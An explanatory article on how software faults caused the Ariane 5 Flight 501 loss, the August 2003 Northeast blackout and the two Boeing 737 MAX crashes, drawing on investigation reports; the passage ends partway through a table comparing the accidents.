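The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, accepted the Board's account of the events but rejected this conclusion. He argues that the programmers wrote the conversion correctly, and that it overflowed because nobody had told them how large the horizontal bias could become. The bias depends on the rocket's speed, and he thinks the system engineers, who design the whole system and divide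 it into parts, should have found its range and put it in the specification.

Le Lann supports this with a thought experiment. If the project had built the conversion into a chip instead of writing it as a program, with the same 16-bit space for the result, the flight would have ended the same way, and the Board would presumably have called the failure a hardware error. He concludes that neither "software error" nor "hardware error" identifies the cause.

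Le Lann's other main objection is to the Board's reference to "considerable redundancy" in the rocket's equipment. He points out that a third or fourth guidance unit of the same kind would have failed too. He thinks engineers must either prove the design correct or use units of different designs, although experiments have shown that independently written programs can share errors. He also warned that Ariane 5 might still have other faults of this type even if its next two flights succeeded.

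Le Lann had a stake in the answer because his research group was developing a method for proving system designs correct. He conceded that such methods were too new for anyone to blame the engineers for not using them. A proof is also only as reliable as the flight data it uses, and the partners had agreed to leave those data out. Le Lann replied that his method would have required someone to ask for the range of possible values before programming began.

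In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) proposed a programming method as the remedy. They argued that reusable code should state the conditions it depends on in a form that reviewers and testing tools can check, and that the limit on the horizontal bias should have been in the program itself. Garlington doubted that this would have helped, because reviewers without Ariane 5's flight path could not have known that it broke the condition. He also noticed that their published sample check worked on a number that was already an integer. The error happened during the conversion to an integer, so the check would have come too late.

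The Board and Le Lann disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Board itself reported that the supplier had only followed its specification and that the partners had jointly left the flight path out of it, and it recommended including such data in future. But the evidence favours Le Lann's view that the mistake was applying an old specification to a new rocket. Checking the code against that specification would not have revealed the mistake, because the two agreed.

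### The loss

Estimates of the cost differ, and they do not all cover the same things. Le Lann puts the loss at about 1.9 billion francs ($370 million) and a year's delay to the programme. Jézéquel and Meyer give $500 million, as does *L'analyseur statique ASTRÉE* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2011), a chapter on a tool that searches programs for errors of this kind. The magazine Flight International reported that the four satellites alone were worth $400 million, more than Le Lann's total.

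The satellites belonged to Cluster, an ESA mission to study how the Sun affects the space around the Earth. They had taken about ten years of work and were launched free of charge because this was a test flight. In March 1997 ESA's member states agreed to repeat the mission (ESA, *Cluster will fly again!*, 1997), and FlightGlobal put the cost of the replacement at $248 million.

Investigators found the cause much faster than anyone had with the Therac-25, and the Board finished its report about six weeks after the explosion. The rocket had transmitted data throughout the flight, and searchers recovered both guidance units from the wreckage. Recovering the active unit mattered most, because the system could transmit a detailed failure record only from the first unit to stop, which was the backup. The active unit's record survived in its memory.

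Nobody was hurt, mainly because nobody was on board and the rocket was still close to the launch pad. It broke up at an altitude of about 4 kilometres, 1 kilometre from the pad, and the wreckage fell over some 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. The self-destruct system also worked as intended. It did not rely on the guidance units, because broken links between the boosters and the main stage were enough to set it off.

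## How did a failed alarm contribute to the 2003 blackout?

On 14 August 2003, an alarm program stalled in an Ohio control room. Unlike the software that aimed the Therac-25's beam or steered Ariane 5, this program only alerted operators when a power line or generator dropped out. It failed silently, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, and they needed about an hour and a half to notice the failure.

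The control room belonged to FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from computer logs, recorded phone calls and simulations of the grid.

### Why losing one line endangers the others

In 2003 nobody could store electricity cheaply in large quantities, so power stations had to generate it at the moment customers used it. Power divides among all the lines between the generators and the customers, with more flowing where the resistance is lower, and operators cannot choose its route. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others at once. Suppose three equal lines carry 60 units each, and each can safely carry 100. If one drops out, the other two carry 90 each, which is still safe. If another drops out, the last line has to carry 180, and protective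 equipment disconnects it. The industry's rules therefore required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to restore that margin by changing the output of power stations or, as a last resort, by cutting off some customers, which engineers call load shedding.

### The afternoon of 14 August

The day was warm, but demand was well below the record. All times are Eastern Daylight Time.

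| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The regional coordinator's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A large generator at Eastlake, on Lake Erie, shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's operators receive their last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | The server that runs the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and shuts off |
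| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and shuts off |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and shuts off for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that his screens are not updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line shuts off, and the blackout begins to spread |
| 16:13 | The spread is essentially over |

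The regional coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 control areas, including FirstEnergy's. Its state estimator combined live measurements with a model of the grid to calculate the flow on each line. Another program used the results to predict what would happen if a particular line failed. At 12:15 the estimator's results stopped making sense because the model showed a line in service that had shut off. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model, and forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch.

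MISO noticed the problem at about 14:40. By then a line in southern Ohio had hit a tree, and the model still showed it as working, so the estimator failed again. The estimator did not return to normal until 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread. For most of the afternoon, MISO could not warn FirstEnergy that losing one more line would overload others.

FirstEnergy's alarm program checked incoming measurements and alerted operators when a value crossed a limit or a switch changed position. After 14:14 it got stuck on one event. New data piled up behind that event and overflowed the memory set aside for them, and at 14:41 the server failed. As designed, the system moved everything to a backup server, including the alarm program in its stuck state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Like Ariane 5's second guidance unit, the backup server protected only against hardware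 failures, not faulty software.

The system gave no warning when its alarm program stopped working. The failing servers did automatically page FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server, saw all the expected programs running and thought they had solved the problem. They did not tell the operators about the failures or ask whether alarms were coming in.

The operators had clues of their own. Some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three, and charts in the control room drew flat lines. The lack of alarms was another clue. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the rules for running the grid, found in its own July 2004 report that scores of routine alarms would have arrived on a typical day in the time the operators took to become suspicious. The rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting correct data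 and sending them to neighbouring companies. The operators could have found the same data by checking their screens one by one, but without an alarm they saw no reason to.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three of the 345,000-volt lines that supplied the Cleveland area. Lines heat up and sag as they carry more power, but these three were within their limits when they touched trees. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying 44 percent of its rated load, Hanna–Juniper 88 percent, and Star–South Canton 93 percent of its emergency rating. The Task Force blames the trees, which FirstEnergy had allowed to grow into space it should have kept clear. After each loss, more power moved to the remaining lines, including smaller ones at 138,000 volts. Sixteen of the smaller lines eventually failed, and customers in and around Akron lost power.

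### The phone calls

People outside the control room kept calling with evidence that something was wrong. American Electric Power (AEP), which ran the grid to the south, called at 14:32 about Star–South Canton, a line between its grid and FirstEnergy's that had shut off for a moment and come back on. AEP called again at 15:19, after checking the equipment on site. A FirstEnergy operator replied that he had received no alarms and therefore saw no problem. AEP then treated its own readings as a "fluke".

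At 15:35 and just after, two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre reported electrical disturbances. One operator thought it must be "somebody else's problem". A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper line touch a tree, but named a different line when they reported it at 15:45. The operator could see that power was still flowing on the line they named, so the report added to the confusion. A minute later the operator of the Perry nuclear plant called for the third time and warned, "We ain't going to be here much longer". As late as 15:56, FirstEnergy's staff believed that the trouble was outside their grid and that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

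The operators seldom told each other what they had heard. They kept separate handwritten logs, one worked across the hall from the others, and the control room had no wall map showing which lines were in service. Each caller's report could be explained away when considered alone, as could each Therac-25 burn.

### How the blackout spread

At 16:06, a protective relay shut off the Sammis–Star line, although the line had not touched a tree and had no short circuit. Such relays disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit, which they identify by low voltage and high current. An overloaded line on a weakened grid can give the same readings, as happened here.

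Relays then disconnected many other lines in the same way. Some had a setting meant as a backup for distant faults, and this setting made the blackout spread faster and further. Ariane 5's engineers had also written a shutdown rule that suited broken parts but did harm when the parts were working.

With the direct routes gone, power surged from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario to reach customers in Michigan and Ohio, until relays cut those lines too. This left the northeastern grid isolated, with too little generation to meet its demand. Protective equipment disconnected generators to prevent damage, which made the shortage worse. By 16:13 the region had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. Most of New England kept its power because its generation and demand happened to be nearly in balance. Québec also escaped because its links to its neighbours used direct current,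 which does not easily transmit disturbances.

### The fault in the alarm program

At first nobody knew why the alarm program had stalled. The Blaster worm, a malicious program that spread from computer to computer, had begun to disrupt the internet three days earlier, and a statement attributed to al-Qaeda claimed responsibility for the blackout. The Task Force found no evidence that the worm or al-Qaeda had played a part.

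The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (April 2004) reports GE Energy's explanation of the alarm failure in its XA/21 control system. Two running programs shared a data structure in memory, and a coding error let both write to it at the same time, a fault known as a race condition. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

An invented example shows how two harmless actions can produce such a loop. Suppose the program keeps its alarms in numbered slots, and each slot also records the number of the next one. The last alarm is in slot 6, and two processes each want to add a new one:

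1. Both processes look for a free slot at nearly the same moment, and both find slot 7.
2. The first process writes its alarm into slot 7, records in slot 6 that slot 7 comes next, and marks slot 7 as the end of the list.
3. The second process writes its own alarm over the one in slot 7. It then looks up the end of the list, finds slot 7, and records there that slot 7 comes next.
4. The program that reads the list reaches slot 7, goes on to the next slot, which is slot 7, and never gets any further.

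If the second process had started a moment later, it would have taken slot 8 and nothing would have gone wrong. In the XA/21, the two processes could collide only during an interval of a few milliseconds. GE's engineers searched about a million lines of code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. They reproduced the failure in a laboratory in Florida by feeding alarms to the program while slowing it down, which widened the interval in which the processes could collide. The search took about eight weeks, and that autumn GE sent a correction to more than 100 utilities.

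Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that the XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without showing the fault, and that more testing might not have found it. If the fault appeared once in that time, which is over 340 years, a year of continuous testing would have had about a 0.3 percent chance of exposing it. This assumes that the fault was equally likely at any hour. But GE traced it to an unusual combination of events and alarms, so engineers might have had a better chance of finding it by sending the program many simulated events and alarms at once.

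Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, was less forgiving. He argued that the same kinds of failure kept recurring because companies ignored a large body of research on how to build reliable software.

FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before in other ways, and one employee told investigators he was not surprised when it failed again. A separate program that raised an alarm whenever the alarm program stopped responding would have caught this failure within minutes, whatever the cause. The Therac-20's circuits had given the same kind of protection.

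### How much did the software matter?

The Task Force sorts the causes into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the grid around Cleveland and Akron was.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that the condition of their grid was getting worse.
- FirstEnergy did not control the trees along its lines.
- The regional coordinators, including MISO, did not give effective help in diagnosing the problem.

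The alarm failure falls under the operators' lack of awareness. Even there, the Task Force criticises missing procedures, untested repairs and the lack of backup tools more than the code. NERC does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, arguing that the causes lay in what people and organisations decided or neglected to do.

There is a good case that the blackout could have happened without the software fault. Trees disabled the three main lines, and FirstEnergy had not studied what would happen if it lost several important parts of its grid at once. If the Perry nuclear plant had shut down after 15:05, the area would have been close to voltage collapse. Blackouts also happen without a broken alarm. One on 10 August 1996 affected 7.5 million people after lines in the north-western United States sagged into trees. Operators did not realise for more than an hour that their grid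 was no longer secure, and they had not done new studies of how to run it after the first losses.

The argument that the software failure mattered rests on the hour between the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin and Sammis–Star lines. The Task Force's simulations indicate that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed would have prevented the wider blackout. That was more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that year, but only about one fortieth of what the blackout eventually cut off. A smaller cut before 15:41 might also have been enough. In one place the Task Force treats cutting demand as effective until Sammis–Star failed at 16:06, but in another it warns that 15:46 may already have been too late.

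An earlier episode suggests that a well-informed operator can stop a blackout. On 2 July 1996 a line in Idaho touched a tree, and the failure spread and cut power to 2 million people. Similar conditions returned the next day, and voltage again began to collapse around Boise. This time an operator contained the collapse by manually cutting off some customers.

But FirstEnergy's operators might not have done the same even if their alarms had worked. They had little emergency training and no simulator practice. The company had no automatic load shedding for such an event and few switches that could cut off customers remotely. By about 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the company did not declare an emergency or begin shedding load in the remaining 20 minutes. By then it may have been too late, and the operators still did not know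 which lines they had lost.

The Task Force describes the computer failures and the tree contacts as the most important causes of the blackout, and the evidence supports that judgment. NERC makes a stronger claim, that each cause was necessary and all of them together were sufficient. This is probably too strong, because NERC itself says only that removing any one cause "could have" broken the chain. The software fault took away most of the time in which people could have acted, at a company that was poorly prepared to use that time, but it did not overload any lines.

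### The cost, and deaths without a known victim

The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost a net 18.9 million hours of work, and its economic output fell by 0.7 percent that August.

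News reports at the time linked only a handful of deaths to the blackout, and five years later Scientific American put the number at 11 or more. Counts like this include only deaths obviously connected to the loss of power, such as those in a fire started by a candle. They leave out a heart patient who died in an overheated flat, or after climbing many flights of stairs because the lift had stopped, unless someone noticed the connection.

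In *Lights Out* (2012), the public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell tried to include such deaths for New York City by estimating excess deaths, which are the deaths in a period minus the number that would have occurred anyway. To estimate how many people would have died without the blackout, they fitted a statistical model to the city's daily death counts from 1987 to 2005, accounting for the weather, the season and long-term trends. They attributed the deaths above the number the model predicted for 14 and 15 August 2003 to the blackout.

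They found that accidental deaths had risen by 122 percent and deaths from other causes by 25 percent, for a total of about 90 excess deaths. The 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data, were wide, running from 28 to 287 percent for accidental deaths and from 12 to 41 percent for non-accidental ones. The method would also attribute to the blackout any extra deaths caused by something else unusual on those two days. But both ranges are entirely above zero, so the blackout probably killed many more people than reports at the time suggested.

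Nobody can identify the victims of most of these deaths. Suppose a city expects 100 deaths from illness over two days and records 125. The blackout presumably caused about 25 of them, but the death certificates list the usual diseases, and nobody can tell which 25 people would otherwise have lived. No family could have known that it had reason to sue, and no investigator could have traced a particular death to the alarm program the way Fritz Hager traced the Tyler overdoses to the Therac-25's code.

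The estimate of 90 deaths covers only New York City, where about a sixth of the affected people lived. The total was probably higher, but multiplying 90 by six would be unreliable because New York depends unusually heavily on lifts and underground trains. The software was also only one cause of the blackout that led to these deaths. Still, the deaths remove the doubt about whether the blackout meets the OECD's threshold for a serious incident, which covers deaths that a system causes indirectly.

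### From voluntary to mandatory rules

The industry had founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout that affected 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. NERC wrote rules for running the grid but relied on peer pressure to enforce them. Investigators of earlier blackouts had recommended better control of trees and better displays for operators, but NERC had no systematic way to check whether anyone had acted on this advice. NERC found seven violations of its rules in the events that led to the 2003 blackout, but it had no authority to penalise the companies responsible.

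The Task Force considered one of its 46 recommendations the most important: that Congress make the reliability rules mandatory, with penalties for companies that broke them. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. In March 2007, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the transmission of electricity between states, approved 83 of NERC's standards, including rules on trees near power lines and on training operators. They became enforceable that June, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. GE distributed its software correction within a few months of the blackout, but the enforceable rules took almost four years.

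## How did one faulty sensor bring down two 737 MAX airliners?

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, could tilt an airliner's tailplane and push its nose down without a command from the pilots. FirstEnergy's alarm program, by contrast, could only inform people or fail to. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and a diver died while searching for the victims. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS was responding to false readings from a single sensor.

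### Why Boeing added MCAS

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. A hand held flat out of a car window rises when its front edge tilts up. If it tilts too far, the lift collapses and the wind just pushes the hand back. A wing that loses lift this way has stalled. Each side of a 737's nose has a small vane that turns with the airflow, and a sensor measures the vane's angle.

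The tailplane is the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft. Pilots change pitch briefly by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged surfaces, called elevators, on the tailplane's rear edge. For a lasting change, they trim the aircraft by pressing thumb switches that run an electric motor, which tilts the whole tailplane. The 737's trim scale runs from 0, the furthest nose-down setting, to about 17, and each unit is one degree. If the tailplane tilts too far towards 0, pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column alone.

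The 737 MAX burned less fuel than its predecessor, the 737 NG, but its larger engines had to be mounted higher and further forward. FAA (2020), the US regulator's review of the aircraft, explains that this made the control column feel too light near a stall and in tight turns. US rules require a heavier pull in those conditions, and Boeing met them with software called MCAS. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down, so that pilots had to pull harder. Airliners seldom fly in these conditions, so few pilots would ever have experienced MCAS activating if its sensor had worked.

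### One activation, step by step

The 737 MAX has two flight control computers, which take turns to be in charge on successive flights. The original version of MCAS worked as follows:

1. The computer in charge read the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side and did not compare it with the other one.
2. If the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the reading was above a threshold, MCAS tilted the tailplane nose-down. It moved at 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds.
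3. If the reading then fell far enough, MCAS moved the tailplane back.
4. If a pilot pressed the trim switches, MCAS stopped and the pilot's command took over.
5. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again if the reading was still high. It moved the tailplane by a further amount from wherever it now was.

With a working sensor, lowering the nose reduces the reading, and the cycle ends. A sensor that reads far too high can keep the cycle going whatever the aircraft does. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's account of the Lion Air crash, explains that the design assumed pilots would always trim the aircraft completely back to neutral. If MCAS instead moves the tailplane down by 2.5 units each cycle and the pilot brings it back by only 1.5, a tailplane that starts at 5 units reaches its limit of 0 within five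 cycles. Because MCAS had no limit on its total movement, it could move the tailplane much farther than the 2.5 degrees allowed in a single movement.

Boeing also weakened an existing interlock. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column operates switches that stop the motor from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to trim against the pilot's pull, so Boeing changed the first officer's set of switches to allow this. Pilots could still turn off the motor with two cutout switches between their seats, but first they had to recognise that the tailplane was the problem.

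### How MCAS gained authority

After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from NASA, its own staff and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where a small movement of the tailplane is enough. It later adapted the software to counter a tendency to pitch up near a stall at low speed. The tailplane has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The first version had also required a high g-force, the force that presses people into their seats in a tight turn. Boeing dropped that condition because an aircraft approaching a stall at low speed may not produce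 a high g-force. A false angle-of-attack reading was then enough to start MCAS in ordinary flight.

Manufacturers rate possible malfunctions as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one broken sensor could cause it. The rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond, and official guidance allowed Boeing to assume they would respond in about four seconds.

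That assumption helps explain why the larger limit caused so little alarm. In four seconds, MCAS could move the tailplane by 4 × 0.27, or about 1.1 degrees. If pilots always stopped it by then, it would never use the remaining 1.4 degrees that the new limit allowed. If they took ten seconds, it would reach the limit. The assumption also made repeated activations look harmless, because the tenth would be no worse than the first if pilots fully corrected each one.

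Boeing had evidence that pilots might take longer to respond than it had assumed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a Boeing test pilot who needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share that finding with the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, or identified how the changes might add to pilots' workload.

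### The flight that survived

The Lion Air aircraft had a different fault at first. From 26 October 2018 the captain's display sometimes lost its speed and altitude readings, and two days later mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement, which the Florida repair company Xtra Aerospace had refurbished a year earlier, read about 21 degrees too high.

The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. The captain's control column shook for the whole flight, falsely warning of a stall. The crew also saw warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit, used the cutout switches.

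They landed safely, but their report to the mechanics did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches. According to KNKT, mechanics could have corrected the problem only by following the procedure for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors, and there was no warning that the sensors disagreed.

Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. But the display software showed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, and about 80 percent of airlines had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing warning did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

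### Lion Air Flight 610

The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta at 6:20 with a new crew. Switching on the aircraft's power always put the left computer in charge, which may be why the faulty left sensor controlled MCAS on two flights in a row.

The captain's column began to shake as the nose lifted. When the flaps came up two minutes later, the tailplane moved nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed the nose back up and asked for the flaps to be extended again. Having the flaps out kept MCAS off, but he could not have known that because the manuals did not mention the system.

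The flaps came up again at 6:25. MCAS then pushed the nose down 21 times in about five minutes, by a count of the activations in KNKT's timeline. The crew corrected it with the trim switches each time, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. The captain had asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist at 6:21, but the first officer took almost four minutes to find it. It was also the wrong checklist, since the crew needed the one for a runaway tailplane.

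At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, apparently without explaining that he had been correcting the trim every few seconds. The first officer usually pressed the trim switches for only a second or two at a time, and MCAS moved the tailplane from 5.4 units to 0.3 in under a minute. The first officer was pulling the column with a force of 93 pounds (42 kilograms). When he exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK. The recording stopped 18 seconds later.

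### The decision to keep flying

Indonesian investigators shared the first flight recorder data with the FAA on 4 November. Three days later the agency issued an emergency directive requiring pilots to follow a revised procedure for a runaway tailplane. According to the House Committee, the directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines within days, and many pilots were angry that nobody had told them about it before.

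The FAA based its confidence in pilots largely on the flight from Denpasar. It concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could work out the problem with existing procedures. The evidence for this was thin, because only two crews had faced the fault and the one that survived had help from a third pilot.

The House Committee reports that in December 2018 the FAA estimated the fleet could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over its life if nobody corrected MCAS. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault within ten seconds. If only 90 did, it would have been ten times as high. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

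The 15 estimated crashes were spread over decades, so the chance of one in the months that Boeing needed seemed small, and regulators often allow flights to continue while a manufacturer prepares a repair. But the calculation assumed that pilots could be relied on to handle a failure, the same assumption that had made MCAS look safe, and the only two cases gave little support for it.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

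Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on a clear morning, four months after the directive. The crew soon reported a "flight control problem", according to *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. The left sensor read about 75 degrees and the right about 15. MCAS activated once the flaps were up.

This time the crew used the cutout switches, as the directive required. The switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to move the tailplane by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tailplane kept them from turning the wheel. They switched the electric trim back on and used it briefly, but MCAS started again a few seconds later and put the aircraft into a dive. It crashed six minutes after take-off.

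China and European countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. On 13 March the agency received evidence from the wreckage that the second aircraft had been in a configuration in which MCAS could operate, and satellite data showed a flight path similar to Lion Air's. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX that day, 135 days after the first crash.

### What the certification missed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The description and safety analysis of MCAS were spread across many documents, which made it hard to judge whether the system complied with the rules. Much of the design reused data and assumptions from an earlier version of the aircraft without enough checks that they still applied, the same kind of mistake Ariane 5's engineers had made with the horizontal bias.

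The rules for modified aircraft added to the problem. The FAA had certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX counted as a new version of it, so Boeing had to show that the parts it changed, and the areas those changes affected, met the requirements. It did not have to analyse how everything worked together. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that it was inadequate for interacting systems.

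The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Regulators in many countries do this, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to it in principle. But the FAA had too few specialists on the project and knew too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's work on it. The reviewers also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

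The draft pilots' manual described MCAS, but the description was taken out during certification, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of what the system did. The House Committee traces this to Boeing's goal of sparing airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

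The House Committee is harsher than the technical reviewers and accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning it served the company it was supposed to regulate. This is a political body's judgment, and Republicans on the committee did not write the report. The facts about the single sensor are hard to dispute. Boeing's KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft, has a version of MCAS that uses two sensors. False angle-of-attack data had also made an Airbus pitch down on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008.

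### How much did maintenance and the crews matter?

Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Five concern the aircraft's design, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and missing information or warnings. The other four are the miscalibrated sensor, the test that should have caught it, the incomplete report from the previous flight, and the crew's handling of the emergency.

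There is strong evidence of maintenance failures. The standard test after installation would have revealed the bias if the mechanics had done it correctly, but KNKT could not establish that they had. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that the FAA revoked Xtra Aerospace's repair certificate. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reported that investigators said Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs.

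In the crew's training records, instructors had noted in 2014 that the first officer failed to identify the right emergency checklist, and in 2016 that he had difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight. In 2017 an instructor wrote that the captain's teamwork in the cockpit needed to improve.

Investigators disagreed more sharply about Flight 302. Ethiopia's investigators concluded in December 2022 that the crew could not have recovered the aircraft, and suggested that a production defect had caused the sensor to fail. FlightGlobal reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) rejected both points. It thought a bird had probably broken off the sensor's vane, and argued that proper crew management "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that French investigators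 also identified pilot error as a critical factor, although neither agency disputed Boeing's role. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, both agencies complained that the Ethiopian report ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders.

The critics are probably right that a better-managed flight could have survived, since the trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But Boeing and the FAA needed to know how ordinary crews would respond to a shaking control column and several conflicting warnings, and only one of the three crews that faced the fault landed safely. In 2019 the NTSB urged the FAA to make manufacturers consider how simultaneous alarms affect pilots.

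Maintenance also can't fully explain the two accidents. A correct test in Denpasar would have saved Flight 610 but not Flight 302, whose sensor failed for a different reason. The airlines, mechanics and crews were different, but both aircraft had a design in which one false reading could repeatedly push the nose down.

### The redesign

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. FAA (2020) describes the main changes to MCAS:

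| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | One | Both; MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Activations while the reading stays high | Could repeat five seconds after each use of the trim switches | One |
| Limit on movement | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no limit on the total | Up to 2.5 degrees in total, and never so far that pilots cannot control the aircraft with the column |
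| Warning that the sensors disagree | Only with an optional display | On every aircraft |

Any one of the first three changes might have prevented both crashes. The two sensors on Flight 610 differed by 21 degrees, almost four times the new threshold. With two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right, so MCAS stops. Stopping is safe because losing MCAS only makes the column feel too light in rare conditions, whereas Ariane 5 could not fly without its guidance units.

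While reviewing the new software, engineers found that a fault in the flight computers could also move the tailplane wrongly. The fault was extremely unlikely, but pilots would have had to react quickly to survive it. Boeing made the two computers check each other's commands. The FAA now required that safety not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the tailplane system. This reversed the reasoning behind the original hazard rating and the 2018 directive.

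The FAA also required new pilot training, including simulator sessions, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service. The company that made the sensors added an independent final check to its repair instructions.

### Changes to the law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The Act also gives the FAA more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf, and requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems to look for hazards throughout an aircraft's life.

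The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking and displaying warnings to the crew. The 737 MAX did not have one, and Boeing had not yet finished certifying two versions of it. Congress exempted them just before the deadline. In return, it required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data to the whole 737 MAX fleet, and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

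## What turns a software fault into deaths or physical damage?

Most software faults never hurt anyone. The race condition that killed two patients in Tyler only blew fuses on the Therac-20, and Ariane 4 flew safely with the number conversion that destroyed Ariane 5. How much harm a fault does depends largely on the equipment and people around the program. Five conditions recur in the four accidents, although no accident fully met all five.

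| Condition | Therac-25 | Ariane 5 | 2003 blackout | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command reaches an actuator without an independent check | Yes | Yes | No: the alarm program moved nothing | Yes |
| The backup shares the fault | In part: the program that set the beam also checked it | Yes | Yes | No: the second sensor worked, but MCAS did not read it |
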